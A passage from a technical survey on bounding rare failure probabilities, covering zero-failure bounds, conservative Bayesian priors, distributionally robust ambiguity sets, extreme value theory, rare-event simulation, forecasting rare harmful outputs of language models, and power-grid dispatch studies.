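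Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure should give the next $t$ hours a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of also being free of failures. There is an even chance that the next $t_0$ hours will be clean. To justify a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion clean hours. If the grid model's 3,000 tests were 3,000 independent hours, the chance of a full year without a failure would be about 26 percent.

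According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that the failure bound from testing is too high for avionics and asks whether the software itself has to meet the full requirement. On the grid, a screening error causes harm only if engineers and protective equipment also miss the problem. If the model and a second check fail independently, each in 1 of 1,000 cases, both fail in 1 of a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. When nobody knows how strongly two failures are related,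 *R-BED* limits the probability of joint failure only to the smaller of the two individual probabilities, which here is still 1 in 1,000.

### Evidence from before the test

If testing cannot supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from earlier knowledge. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. With few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that filling in a complete prior for mathematical convenience "risk[s] dangerously unsound reasoning".

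Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few defensible beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being "90% confident" that a failure probability is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. This has the same structure as DRO, with an ambiguity set of priors instead of data distributions.

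In the grid example, suppose that earlier evidence makes the operator 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ = 1 in 100,000. For the claim that it is at most some higher value $b$, the worst prior puts 90 percent of its weight exactly at $\epsilon$ and 10 percent just above $b$. After $N$ clean tests, the confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^N}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^N+0.1\,(1-b)^N}.$$

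If earlier evidence gives 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, then 3,000 clean tests give 99.4 percent confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000, but only 92 percent that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Reaching 95 percent for 1 in 10,000 takes about 8,300 clean tests, compared with 30,000 without the prior, so the earlier evidence cuts the testing needed by nearly three quarters. For 1 in 100,000, the confidence stays at 90 percent however many clean tests follow, because the worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent just above that rate, and clean tests can't distinguish two rates that close together.

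The worst prior depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that a prior chosen for one quantity can give optimistic results for another. After 3,000 clean tests, the worst prior for the 1 in 1,000 claim gives an expected failure probability of 0.000016. The worst prior for the expected failure probability gives 0.000023, because it puts the 10 percent of prior probability near a failure probability of 1 in 3,000, which clean tests are less able to rule out.

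Conservative inference can also allow for doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, do this for the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be likely to pass a long test. Suppose the grid model fails throughout one week in 100 and at no other time. A test of 3,000 consecutive hours covers about 18 weeks. If the bad weeks occur at random, the model has an 83 percent chance of passing the test without a failure, even though its failure probability is 1 in 100. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to the worst-case probability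 that future operation will be free of failures.

The main objection concerns where the 90 percent comes from. Earlier systems are the obvious source, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of automated driving, notes that small software changes can alter behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. A good development record also supports less confidence than people may expect. If ten products developed by the same method have all met their requirements, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other knowledge still gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents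 "are so often wrong". If an assessor states 90 percent confidence but such judgements are right only 70 percent of the time, a worst-case calculation that starts from 90 percent is not conservative.

A more cautious approach is to expand operation in steps. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for autonomous vehicles, with each period of safe operation supporting the next extension. The steps limit how much is exposed when the first failure comes and give the operator regular occasions to stop. They don't improve the long-run odds. Under the ignorance formula, 3,000 failure-free hours give a 91 percent chance that the next 300 will also be failure-free, but only a 10 percent chance of reaching 30,000 hours in total without a failure, whatever the size of the steps.

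A system can also have a low average failure rate and still be dangerous in some conditions. If 300 of the 3,000 failure-free tests took place on winter evenings, the zero-failure bound for winter evenings alone is about 1 in 100. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, outlines Bayesian models that account for operating conditions instead of relying on a single overall rate.

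### Near misses and targeted tests

Near misses are more common than failures, so they provide data sooner. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, one that also counts borderline cases, raises the rate of the counted event and can bring it within reach of a feasible test. But what the test then limits is the rate of borderline cases. To say something sharper about failures, the operator needs to know how often a near miss becomes one:

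$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\Pr(\text{near miss})\times\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{near miss}).$$

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 grid losses were above 0.4 and count as near misses. With the 5 percent error allowance divided equally between the two factors, the near-miss rate is at most 1.4 percent, and the share of near misses that become failures is at most 11.6 percent. The second bound is high because it is based on only 30 cases. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.0017 on the failure rate, which is worse than the 0.001 from counting failures directly.

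Near misses are useful when they show where to test next. If the operator ran another 3,000 tests on states like those 30, again without a failure, the limit on the second factor would fall to 0.12 percent and the limit on the product to about 1 in 57,000. Another 3,000 ordinary tests without a failure would lower the limit only to 1 in 2,000. The new test states must have the same distribution as near misses in operation, which is hard to establish from 30 examples.

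For vehicles, the closest equivalent is a human driver taking over, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* also studies. Such data depend on how cautious the driver is, and they do not show what the car would have done without the take-over.

Deliberately trying to make a model fail can provide evidence even faster. In an example by Kaur with invented rates, an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A passive benchmark distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to change the odds as much. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however high its success rate. Even an attack that works better on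 unsafe models does not measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

### Certifying an easier quantity

When the desired bound needs too much data, a developer can sometimes certify something else. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do this for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from recorded episodes instead of live trials. An episode is unsafe if its total cost, such as the number of times a robot enters a hazard, exceeds a budget. Their method selects safer episodes and trains on those:

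1. Train a network on pairs of short clips, each labelled with which one is safer, and use it to score every recorded episode.
2. Draw 200 episodes at random and label each as within or over the budget.
3. Take the 15 percent of episodes with the best scores, and use the labelled ones among them to test whether at most 25 percent of the selection is unsafe.
4. If the selection passes at 90 percent confidence, repeat the test with a larger one. Stop at the first that does not pass.
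5. Train a policy to imitate the last selection that passed.

The method tests the selections in a fixed order and stops at the first one that does not pass, so it does not have to divide its 10 percent error allowance among them. With a limit of 25 percent unsafe episodes, it certified a selection on 4 of 15 simulated robot tasks. With a limit of 5 percent, it certified none, because only about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the first selection. Even if all 30 are safe, the zero-failure bound on the unsafe fraction is about 7 percent.

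Haroon and Fleming also wanted to give high-reward episodes more weight in training. The relevant risk is then a weighted average, in which one episode may count about 55 times as much as another. They estimate that a bound valid for any distribution would need roughly 1,000 labelled episodes inside the selection, or about 6,700 labels in all. They use 200 labels and certify the unweighted unsafe fraction, which is easier because it is a simple count. At the weighting that needs 6,700 labels, a certified unweighted fraction of 25 percent implies no useful limit on the weighted risk.

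The 90 percent confidence means that the method has at most a 10 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. It does not limit the chance that a certificate, once issued, is false. On one task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1 percent of repeated draws of the labels, and every one of those certificates was false.

The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. Trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many without a certificate. On a swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. To bound the policies' risk, Haroon and Fleming had to run them and count the episodes that went over budget. Pooling episodes across all 15 tasks gave a binomial upper bound of 22.4 percent on the probability of going over budget.

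## Can the tail be estimated beyond the observed data?

After 3,000 failure-free tests, the zero-failure bound cannot go below about 1 in 1,000. To claim 1 in 100,000 from the same data, an operator has to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about the tail, the part of the distribution with the largest losses. Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably include none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

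### How precision falls with rarity

The usual estimate of a failure probability $p$ is the fraction of $N$ independent tests that fail. Its standard error, as a share of $p$ itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} .$$

The precision therefore depends on the expected number of failures, $Np$. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 expected failures, which takes 10 million tests if the model fails once in 100,000 cases. With 3,000 tests, the relative error is 58 percent for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 580 percent for 1 in 100,000.

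Averages over the tail have the same difficulty, because the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases (the CVaR) uses only about $\alpha N$ data points. For the invented grid model, the worst 1 in 1,000 cases amount to three points. The worst 1 in 100,000 amount to less than one, so the estimate is the largest loss in the test, 0.5, however bad the true tail may be.

### How a KL set inflates a rare probability

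Suppose the operator has a nominal model of the tail, fitted or simulated, that gives failure a probability of $p$. The operator doesn't fully trust it and puts a KL set of radius $r$ around it. The worst distribution in the set raises failure to some higher probability $q$. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every failing case by $q/p$ and that of every other case by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, because uneven changes would use up more of the radius. The divergence from candidate to nominal is then

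$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r .$$

When $p$ and $q$ are both small, the second term is close to $-q$, which leaves

$$q\left(\ln\frac qp-1\right)\approx r .$$

For $p$ = 1 in a million and $r=0.001$, the solution is $q=0.000226$, so the worst-case probability is about 2.3 in 10,000, over 200 times the nominal figure. This solution checks out because $q/p=226$, the natural logarithm of 226 is 5.42, and $0.000226\times(5.42-1)\approx0.001$.

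A radius of 0.001 is small by most standards, and it raises the grid model's average loss only from 0.05 to about 0.0545. But it can multiply the probability of a rare failure many times, because moving 0.02 percent of the probability into failure barely changes the divergence. The one-degree rule for an average, applied to 3,000 points, gives a smaller KL radius of 0.00045, which still allows a worst-case failure probability of 1.2 in 10,000. Keeping the worst case within twice the nominal value would require a radius of about 0.0000004.

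At a radius suited to averages, the nominal probability also hardly affects the bound, which depends mostly on the radius. If better engineering lowered that probability from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the worst case would fall only from 2.3 to 1.0 in 10,000.

### Sets that limit extreme reweighting

A KL set limits the average logarithm of the weights, where a weight $w$ is the new probability of a case divided by its nominal one. A few enormous weights on very rare cases hardly affect that average. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, therefore use Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and also limits higher powers of the weights. Their sets contain every distribution $Q$ for which

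$$\ln\mathbb E_Q\big[w^\lambda\big]\le\Lambda(\lambda)\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0,$$

where the user chooses the function $\Lambda$. For an event with nominal probability $p$, their main theorem then gives

$$Q(\text{event})\le\min_{c>1}\;p^{1/c}\,\exp\!\Big[\tfrac{c-1}{c}\,\Lambda\big(\tfrac1{c-1}\big)\Big].$$

The user chooses $\Lambda$ by specifying how quickly large weights become rare under the nominal model. In one family, the probability of a weight above $w$ falls as a power of $w$, and a single parameter fixes both the power and the largest KL divergence in the set. The table compares this family with a plain KL set when both have a KL limit of 0.001.

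| Nominal probability | Increase allowed by the KL set | Increase allowed by the power-law Rényi set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 in a million | 226 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 in a billion | 96,000 times | 2.8 times |

The improvement comes entirely from the choice of $\Lambda$. In this example, the distribution that defines the edge of the Rényi set more than doubles the nominal density only in regions with a total nominal probability of about 4 in 100 million. A sample of 3,000 points cannot test whether the true tail stays that close to the nominal one. If the true tail departs from the nominal one by more than the set allows, the true distribution is outside the set and the bound does not apply. As with the KL set, every distribution in the Rényi set assigns zero probability to any event that has zero probability under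 the nominal model.

Birrell and colleagues apply the method to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, measured in charge cycles. They wanted to bound the expected value of 1 divided by the lifetime, a failure rate that depends strongly on the few batteries that fail early. A gamma distribution fitted to the data gave 0.00153 per cycle. They estimated a KL distance of 0.074 by resampling and chose the power-law family because the fitted density also follows a power law near zero. This gave an upper limit of 0.00194 per cycle, 27 percent above the gamma estimate. A KL set of any positive radius gives no finite upper limit for this failure rate.

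This is a useful stress test of the fitted model, but Birrell and colleagues know of no rigorous way to estimate the KL distance in this setting, and the power-law form is a modelling choice without a guarantee. The quantity is also an average over all batteries, so the example doesn't show how well the method bounds the probability of a rare event.

### Extreme value theory

A tail can also supply its own evidence. Under mild conditions, the tails of very different distributions come to resemble one family, the generalized Pareto distribution, far enough out. If $a$ is a high threshold, then approximately

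$$\Pr(X>x\mid X>a)=\Big(1+\xi\,\frac{x-a}{u}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

with a scale $u$ and a shape $\xi$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail that falls as a power of $x$. At zero the formula becomes $e^{-(x-a)/u}$, and a negative $\xi$ means that the tail ends at a finite value. Hydrologists and insurers fit the two numbers to the data above the threshold and extrapolate.

The grid losses can't exceed 1, so consider instead the overload in megawatts that a wrong answer leaves on a power line, which has no such limit. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 tests give overloads above 40 MW, that the fitted scale is 10 MW, and that damage begins at 140 MW, which no test reached. The estimated probability of damage is $0.01\times e^{-10}$, or 1 in 2.2 million, if $\xi$ is zero, 1 in 24,000 if $\xi$ is 0.2, and zero if $\xi$ is $-0.1$. With 30 points, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.18, which is too large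 to distinguish these cases.

A lower threshold gives more data points and a smaller standard error, but it may bias the fit because the Pareto formula holds only far out in the tail. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, point out that a small sample may have no threshold at which both the standard error and the bias are acceptable.

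### Assuming only the shape of the tail

Bai and colleagues replace the Pareto formula with a weaker assumption, that the density decreases beyond the threshold, or that it is both decreasing and convex, meaning it flattens out as it falls. Nearly all textbook distributions have such tails. The ambiguity set contains every tail with this shape that agrees with the data on a few quantities, such as the probability beyond the threshold and the density at the threshold. Bai and colleagues use the usual coverage argument that if all these constraints hold together with 95 percent confidence, so does the worst-case limit.

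For the convex case, they use earlier work by Lam and Mottet (2017) to calculate the worst tail. Let $t$ be the probability beyond the threshold, $h$ the height of the density at the threshold and $m$ its steepness there. A convex density can't fall below the straight line that starts at height $h$ with slope $-m$. The triangle under that line has area $h^2/(2m)$, so at least that much probability stays close to the threshold. The rest can be arbitrarily far out. For any point beyond the triangle, the worst case is

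$$t-\frac{h^2}{2m} .$$

For an exponential tail this equals $t/2$, no matter how far out the point is. In the overload example, $t$ is 0.01, so convexity alone limits the probability of damage to 1 in 200. The true value would be 1 in 2.2 million, and even the zero-failure bound from the same 3,000 tests is tighter, at 1 in 1,000. Shape constraints therefore work poorly for extrapolating far beyond the data. They work better when the true tail is heavy, because the worst case is then closer to the truth.

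Bai and colleagues tested the approach closer to the observed data. They drew 500 points from a known distribution and computed a 95 percent upper limit on the probability of falling between its 99th and 99.5th percentiles. The true probability is 0.005. They repeated this 200 times, and the table gives the average limit as a multiple of the true probability. The last row, which is not from their experiments, gives the average exact binomial limit based on the number of points in the interval.

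| Method | Gamma | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shape constraint | 14.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 |
| Decreasing density | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Convex density | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Fitted generalized Pareto tail | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Exact binomial limit | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The limits from the ambiguity sets held in at least 99.5 percent of repetitions, against a target of 95 percent. The fitted Pareto limits held in 97 to 98.5 percent for this interval, so they were also valid, and they were tighter. But they failed closer to the threshold. For an interval starting at the 90th percentile, they held in 65 percent of repetitions for gamma data, 73 percent for log-normal data and 83 percent for Pareto data. Bai and colleagues recommend the fitted tail for estimating an order of magnitude, and the ambiguity set for obtaining a limit that holds at the stated confidence. In this experiment,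 however, the binomial limit, which requires no assumption about shape, was also tighter than the limit from the convex ambiguity set.

### Preserving the tail's rate of decay

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, examines what happens to the worst-case CVaR as the fraction $\alpha$ shrinks and the radius stays fixed. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the answer is exact when losses have no upper limit:

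$$\text{worst-case CVaR}_\alpha=\text{nominal CVaR}_\alpha+\frac r\alpha .$$

The worst distribution uses the whole radius to move the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases further into the tail and leaves the rest unchanged. With the grid model's one-dimensional radius of 0.025, this adds 2.5 to the average loss over the worst 1 percent. The resulting limit is useless because no grid loss exceeds 1.

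Suppose the nominal probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$. Moving from the worst 1 in 100 cases to the worst 1 in 100,000 multiplies the nominal CVaR by 10. According to Deo's asymptotic results, the same move multiplies the worst-case CVaR by about 100 for a chi-square set and 1,000 for a Wasserstein set. For a KL set, the worst-case CVaR is infinite at any positive radius because the set contains distributions with an infinite mean. Chi-square sets inflate lighter tails much less, with the worst-case CVaR approaching 2 times the nominal CVaR for an exponential tail and 1.4 times for a normal one.

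These sets inflate the risk of a heavy-tailed model because they contain distributions with even heavier tails. Deo's remedy is to exclude those, in three steps:

1. Choose an intermediate tail fraction that the data can still support. With 3,000 points it might be 1.8 percent, or 55 points.
2. Estimate the rate at which the tail decays there, and extrapolate it to the much smaller fraction of interest. The extrapolated distribution becomes the centre of the set.
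3. Measure distance from this centre by a divergence that grows faster than any power of the weights, so that a tail heavier than the centre's is infinitely far away.

Deo proves that the worst-case risk then grows at the same rate as the true risk, even for fractions so small that the sample contains no cases from them. For light tails, the ratio of the two risks approaches 1. For heavy tails, only the ratio of their logarithms does, which is much weaker. If the true CVaR is 1,000 and the computed worst case is half that, 500, the ratio of the logarithms is still 0.90.

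Both results hold in the limit, and neither gives a confidence level for a given sample. They also hold for every radius in a fixed range, so in the limit the radius no longer controls how conservative the answer is. Deo reports that the method was much less conservative than standard sets and avoided understating the risk on simulated data, Danish fire losses and stock returns. This is not enough for a safety claim, because the third step also removes the protection against a wrong estimate in the second. If the estimated tail is too light, a larger radius will not bring the true distribution into the set.

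All these tail models can also fail if the worst cases have a different cause from the large losses in the data. Suppose 1 in 20,000 operating points involves a fault in the protective equipment, and the screening model always leaves a damaging overload at those points. A sample of 3,000 points has an 86 percent chance of containing none of them. Even if the other overloads followed an exponential tail exactly, the operator would then estimate a damage probability of 1 in 2.2 million when the true probability is at least 110 times higher. The shape constraints would also be wrong, because the density has a second peak, but the zero-failure bound would still hold.

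### Simulating rare failures

With a simulator, the operator can seek out failures instead of waiting for them. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution $G$ in which failures are common and corrects for this by weighting:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i:\ x_i\text{ fails}}\frac{P(x_i)}{G(x_i)} ,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of cases in normal operation. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If $G$ makes 10 percent of the runs fail, and all the failures have equal weight, about 900 runs give a relative error of 10 percent, instead of 10 million. Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in stages. It keeps the runs that come closest to failing, restarts from them, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the stages. Five stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each also give 1 in 100,000.

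O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to simulated driving. Uesato and colleagues (2019) used a related method for reinforcement learning agents, with a failure predictor trained on earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often small language models produce a rare output, comparing importance sampling with extrapolation from the models' internal values. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods outperformed plain sampling.

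The large savings depend on a $G$ that covers every kind of failure. If half of the failure probability comes from a situation that $G$ almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and its apparent error will still be small. Uesato and colleagues' method has this weakness if the new agent fails in situations that the older versions handled.

More runs also don't correct errors in the simulator, because they only estimate the probability of failure in the simulated world. If the KL divergence between the simulated and real distributions is at most 0.001, a simulated failure probability of 1 in a million is compatible with a real one of 2.3 in 10,000. As with a shift budget, an operator with enough real data to confirm that the divergence is this small could measure the failure rate directly.

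Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately inducing many severe failures in AI systems may be dangerous, even during evaluation. They prefer extrapolation for this reason.

### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Jones and colleagues proposed such an extrapolation in 2025. They score each evaluation prompt by how close the model comes to misbehaving, for example by the probability $p$ of a harmful response, which is informative even if the model never actually gives one. As Schwarzer and Niekum describe it, the forecast takes four steps:

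1. Convert each probability to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, a scale on which the highest values often lie close to a straight line.
2. Take the highest scores, typically ten, and estimate how rare each is. The $i$-th highest of $M$ scores counts as a level that a fraction $i/(M+1)$ of prompts exceeds.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$ to forecast the worst prompt in a deployment of $n$ prompts.

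For example, suppose that among 1,000 evaluation prompts the tenth-riskiest has a 1 in a billion chance of a harmful response and the riskiest has a 1 in a million chance. On this scale, a line through these two points multiplies the exponent by two thirds for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, from 9 to 6 to 4 and so on. The forecast is then 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the worst of a million. Evaluators can therefore forecast a substantial risk without having seen a harmful response.

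The forecast depends on the tail remaining straight and on the evaluation including the kinds of prompt that are riskiest in deployment. In Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, the forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential on the chosen scale, and too high if it is lighter. Random variation in the top scores makes the standard version slightly too high on average. The most serious error occurs when the evaluation misses a rare kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other prompts and may be far too low.

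A forecast of this kind estimates the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Even if the forecast is perfect, the highest of $n$ independent scores will be above it about 63 percent of the time, so it isn't an upper limit.

In practice, the errors can be large. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, they used 250 prompts to forecast for 2,050 others, a deployment only eight times as large as the evaluation. The forecast was about 60 times too low (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the other 39 held-out sets had larger under-predictions.

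No forecaster can predict the risk on rare prompts if the common ones carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model rather than the forecaster. At each training step, they randomly split a large pool of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They use the evaluation set to forecast the deployment's highest scores, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast error. Training could also reduce this error by making the model uniformly dangerous, so the method discards any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. Another loss term preserves the model's normal behaviour. Ordinary safety training may not improve the forecast, because lowering every score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged.

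They evaluated this on two artificial tasks and on the toxic prompts:

- **Password game.** A language model has instructions never to reveal a password. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on average, so a typical error became nearly eight times smaller. Training directly against the risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, achieved factors below 6. The worst-case risk fell about as much as with direct training, and the model's ordinary responses changed far less.
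- **Gridworld.** An agent must reach a goal on a grid that contains rare traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the agent simply trained for a higher reward. With a correction to the forecast added to each, the factors were 52 and 26.
- **Toxic prompts.** A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 over the 40 held-out sets. In the Qwen example, the forecast came within 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two.

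The two artificial tasks were designed to be hard, since the evaluation set usually lacked the rare, risky inputs. But the training pool contained them, which is how the model learned to behave predictably on them. The method therefore needs rare examples in training instead of evaluation, and the forecast can still be too low if a hazard is missing from both.

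## What has been shown in power grids and other infrastructure?

The grid screening model in the earlier examples is invented, but real utilities already rely on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to gradually displace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time. They note that a failed AI model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

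In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports that all of them were piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 38 percent were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds demand forecasting and reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility would also lack the record of inputs and errors needed to compute a statistical bound.

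Most applied work on ambiguity sets is about how to run generators when forecasts are uncertain, not how to train AI models. Of thirteen applied studies from 2020 to 2026, ten are about scheduling or planning energy systems, two about controlling simulated vehicles and one about diagnosing simulated nuclear accidents. Only the nuclear study and one of the energy studies centre on a trained AI model. The violation rates and costs below all come from recorded data or simulation, not from equipment in operation.

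### Keeping a grid within its limits

Economic dispatch sets how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Optimal power flow adds the physics of the network, including limits on lines and voltages. Because wind, sun and demand differ from their forecasts, operators hold some capacity in reserve and require the limits to hold with a high probability, which is called a chance constraint. In the distributionally robust version, the limits must hold with that probability under every distribution in a set around the distribution of past forecast errors.

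For a Wasserstein set of radius $r$, there is a simple test. Let $\alpha$ be the allowed probability of a violation. For each past forecast error, measure the distance to the nearest error that would break a limit. As before, the worst distribution spends the whole radius on the errors closest to a limit. If $\bar d_\alpha$ is the average distance for the closest share $\alpha$ of past errors, moving that share across the limit takes $\alpha\bar d_\alpha$. The schedule therefore passes if

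$$\alpha\,\bar d_\alpha\ge r .$$

With a radius of 0.025 and an allowance of 5 percent, the closest 5 percent of past errors must lie an average of 0.5 units from a violation. Lowering the allowance to 1 in 1,000 raises the required average distance to 25 units.

*Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (2026) applies this test to small-signal stability, the ability of a grid to settle after a small disturbance. It replaces the exact distances to instability with guaranteed underestimates, so the schedule may be more cautious than necessary but still satisfies the constraint. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the grid. The study relies on the usual finite-sample results for coverage of the true distribution, and these require an assumption about the distribution's tail.

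A grid has many limits that must all hold at once. One approach is to divide the allowed failure rate among them. With 100 limits and a total allowance of 5 percent, each limit may fail 0.05 percent of the time, and the required distance rises from 0.5 to 50 units. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch* (2020) instead computes separate bounds for each uncertain quantity. This ignores any correlation between the quantities, and the paper calls a scalable method that preserves correlation an open problem.

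Maghami, Ursavas and Cherukuri (2022), in *A two-step approach to Wasserstein distributionally robust chance- and security-constrained dispatch*, also allow for the loss of generators and lines. They first construct a region of forecast errors that has enough probability under every distribution in the ambiguity set. They then solve a linear robust optimization problem to find a schedule that works for every error in that region. This is much easier than solving the original problem but may give a more expensive schedule.

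### Where the radius comes from

*Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty* (2025) follows the coverage rule, using a concentration inequality that ties the radius to the variance of wind output. That variance depends on how many turbines the planner builds. Doubling the number of turbines doubles every deviation in megawatts, which also doubles the Wasserstein distance between the data and the true distribution. A radius fixed before the decision could therefore be too small for a large wind farm.

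More often, researchers try several radii and compare the results. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) studies groups of energy sources that an operator runs as a single plant. The electricity price is uncertain, and the worst-case cost is the average cost plus the radius times the plant's net exposure to the market. For example, at a radius of 0.5, the worst-case cost for an hour in which the plant buys 10 units of electricity is 5 more than the average cost. The paper mentions cross-validation and finite-sample coverage as ways to choose the radius, but its experiments use preset values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

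A rough calculation suggests that such values may be far below a radius with a coverage guarantee. If the price can vary over a range of 200 and the operator has 365 independent daily prices, the one-dimensional formula gives a radius of about 14 at 95 percent confidence. Reducing it to 2 would take about 50 years of daily prices. A smaller radius may still be the better business choice, because an error here costs money and does not endanger anyone.

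*Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025) treats the radius as a choice that depends on the operator's attitude to risk. The microgrid, a small local energy network, could earn money by selling energy. As the radius grew, its result on new data fell from a profit of \$592.78 to a loss of \$440.19, crossing zero at a radius of about 5.4. At radius zero, the computed profit was \$611.69, about \$19 more than the highest profit on new data at any radius. Robust optimization is meant to prevent this kind of overfitting. With the most cautious method, the computed worst case was a loss of \$815.45, which was \$375 more than the largest loss on new data.

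*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Electricity Imbalance* (2024) fits a model for a system with renewables and storage to data from 2019, then tests it on 100 samples from 2020 and 2021. The test therefore includes some real distribution shift as well as sampling error.

| Radius | Average cost on new data |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72.01 |
| 0.1 | 68.73 |
| 0.03 | 66.37 |
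| 0.01 | 60.31 |
| 0.001 | 65.24 |

The cost was lowest at a radius of 0.01, 8 percent higher at 0.001 and 19 percent higher at 0.2. The rise at 0.001 is more likely to come from overfitting to the 2019 data than from excessive caution, which is the paper's explanation, because a smaller ambiguity set leads to less cautious decisions. The best radius also differed between clusters of data.

At large radii, the limits failed in less than 1 percent of cases. If each of the 100 samples counts as one test, that means no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the violation probability. An operator who chose a radius of 0.01 because it was cheapest in this table would have tuned it on the test years and would need new data to certify the result.

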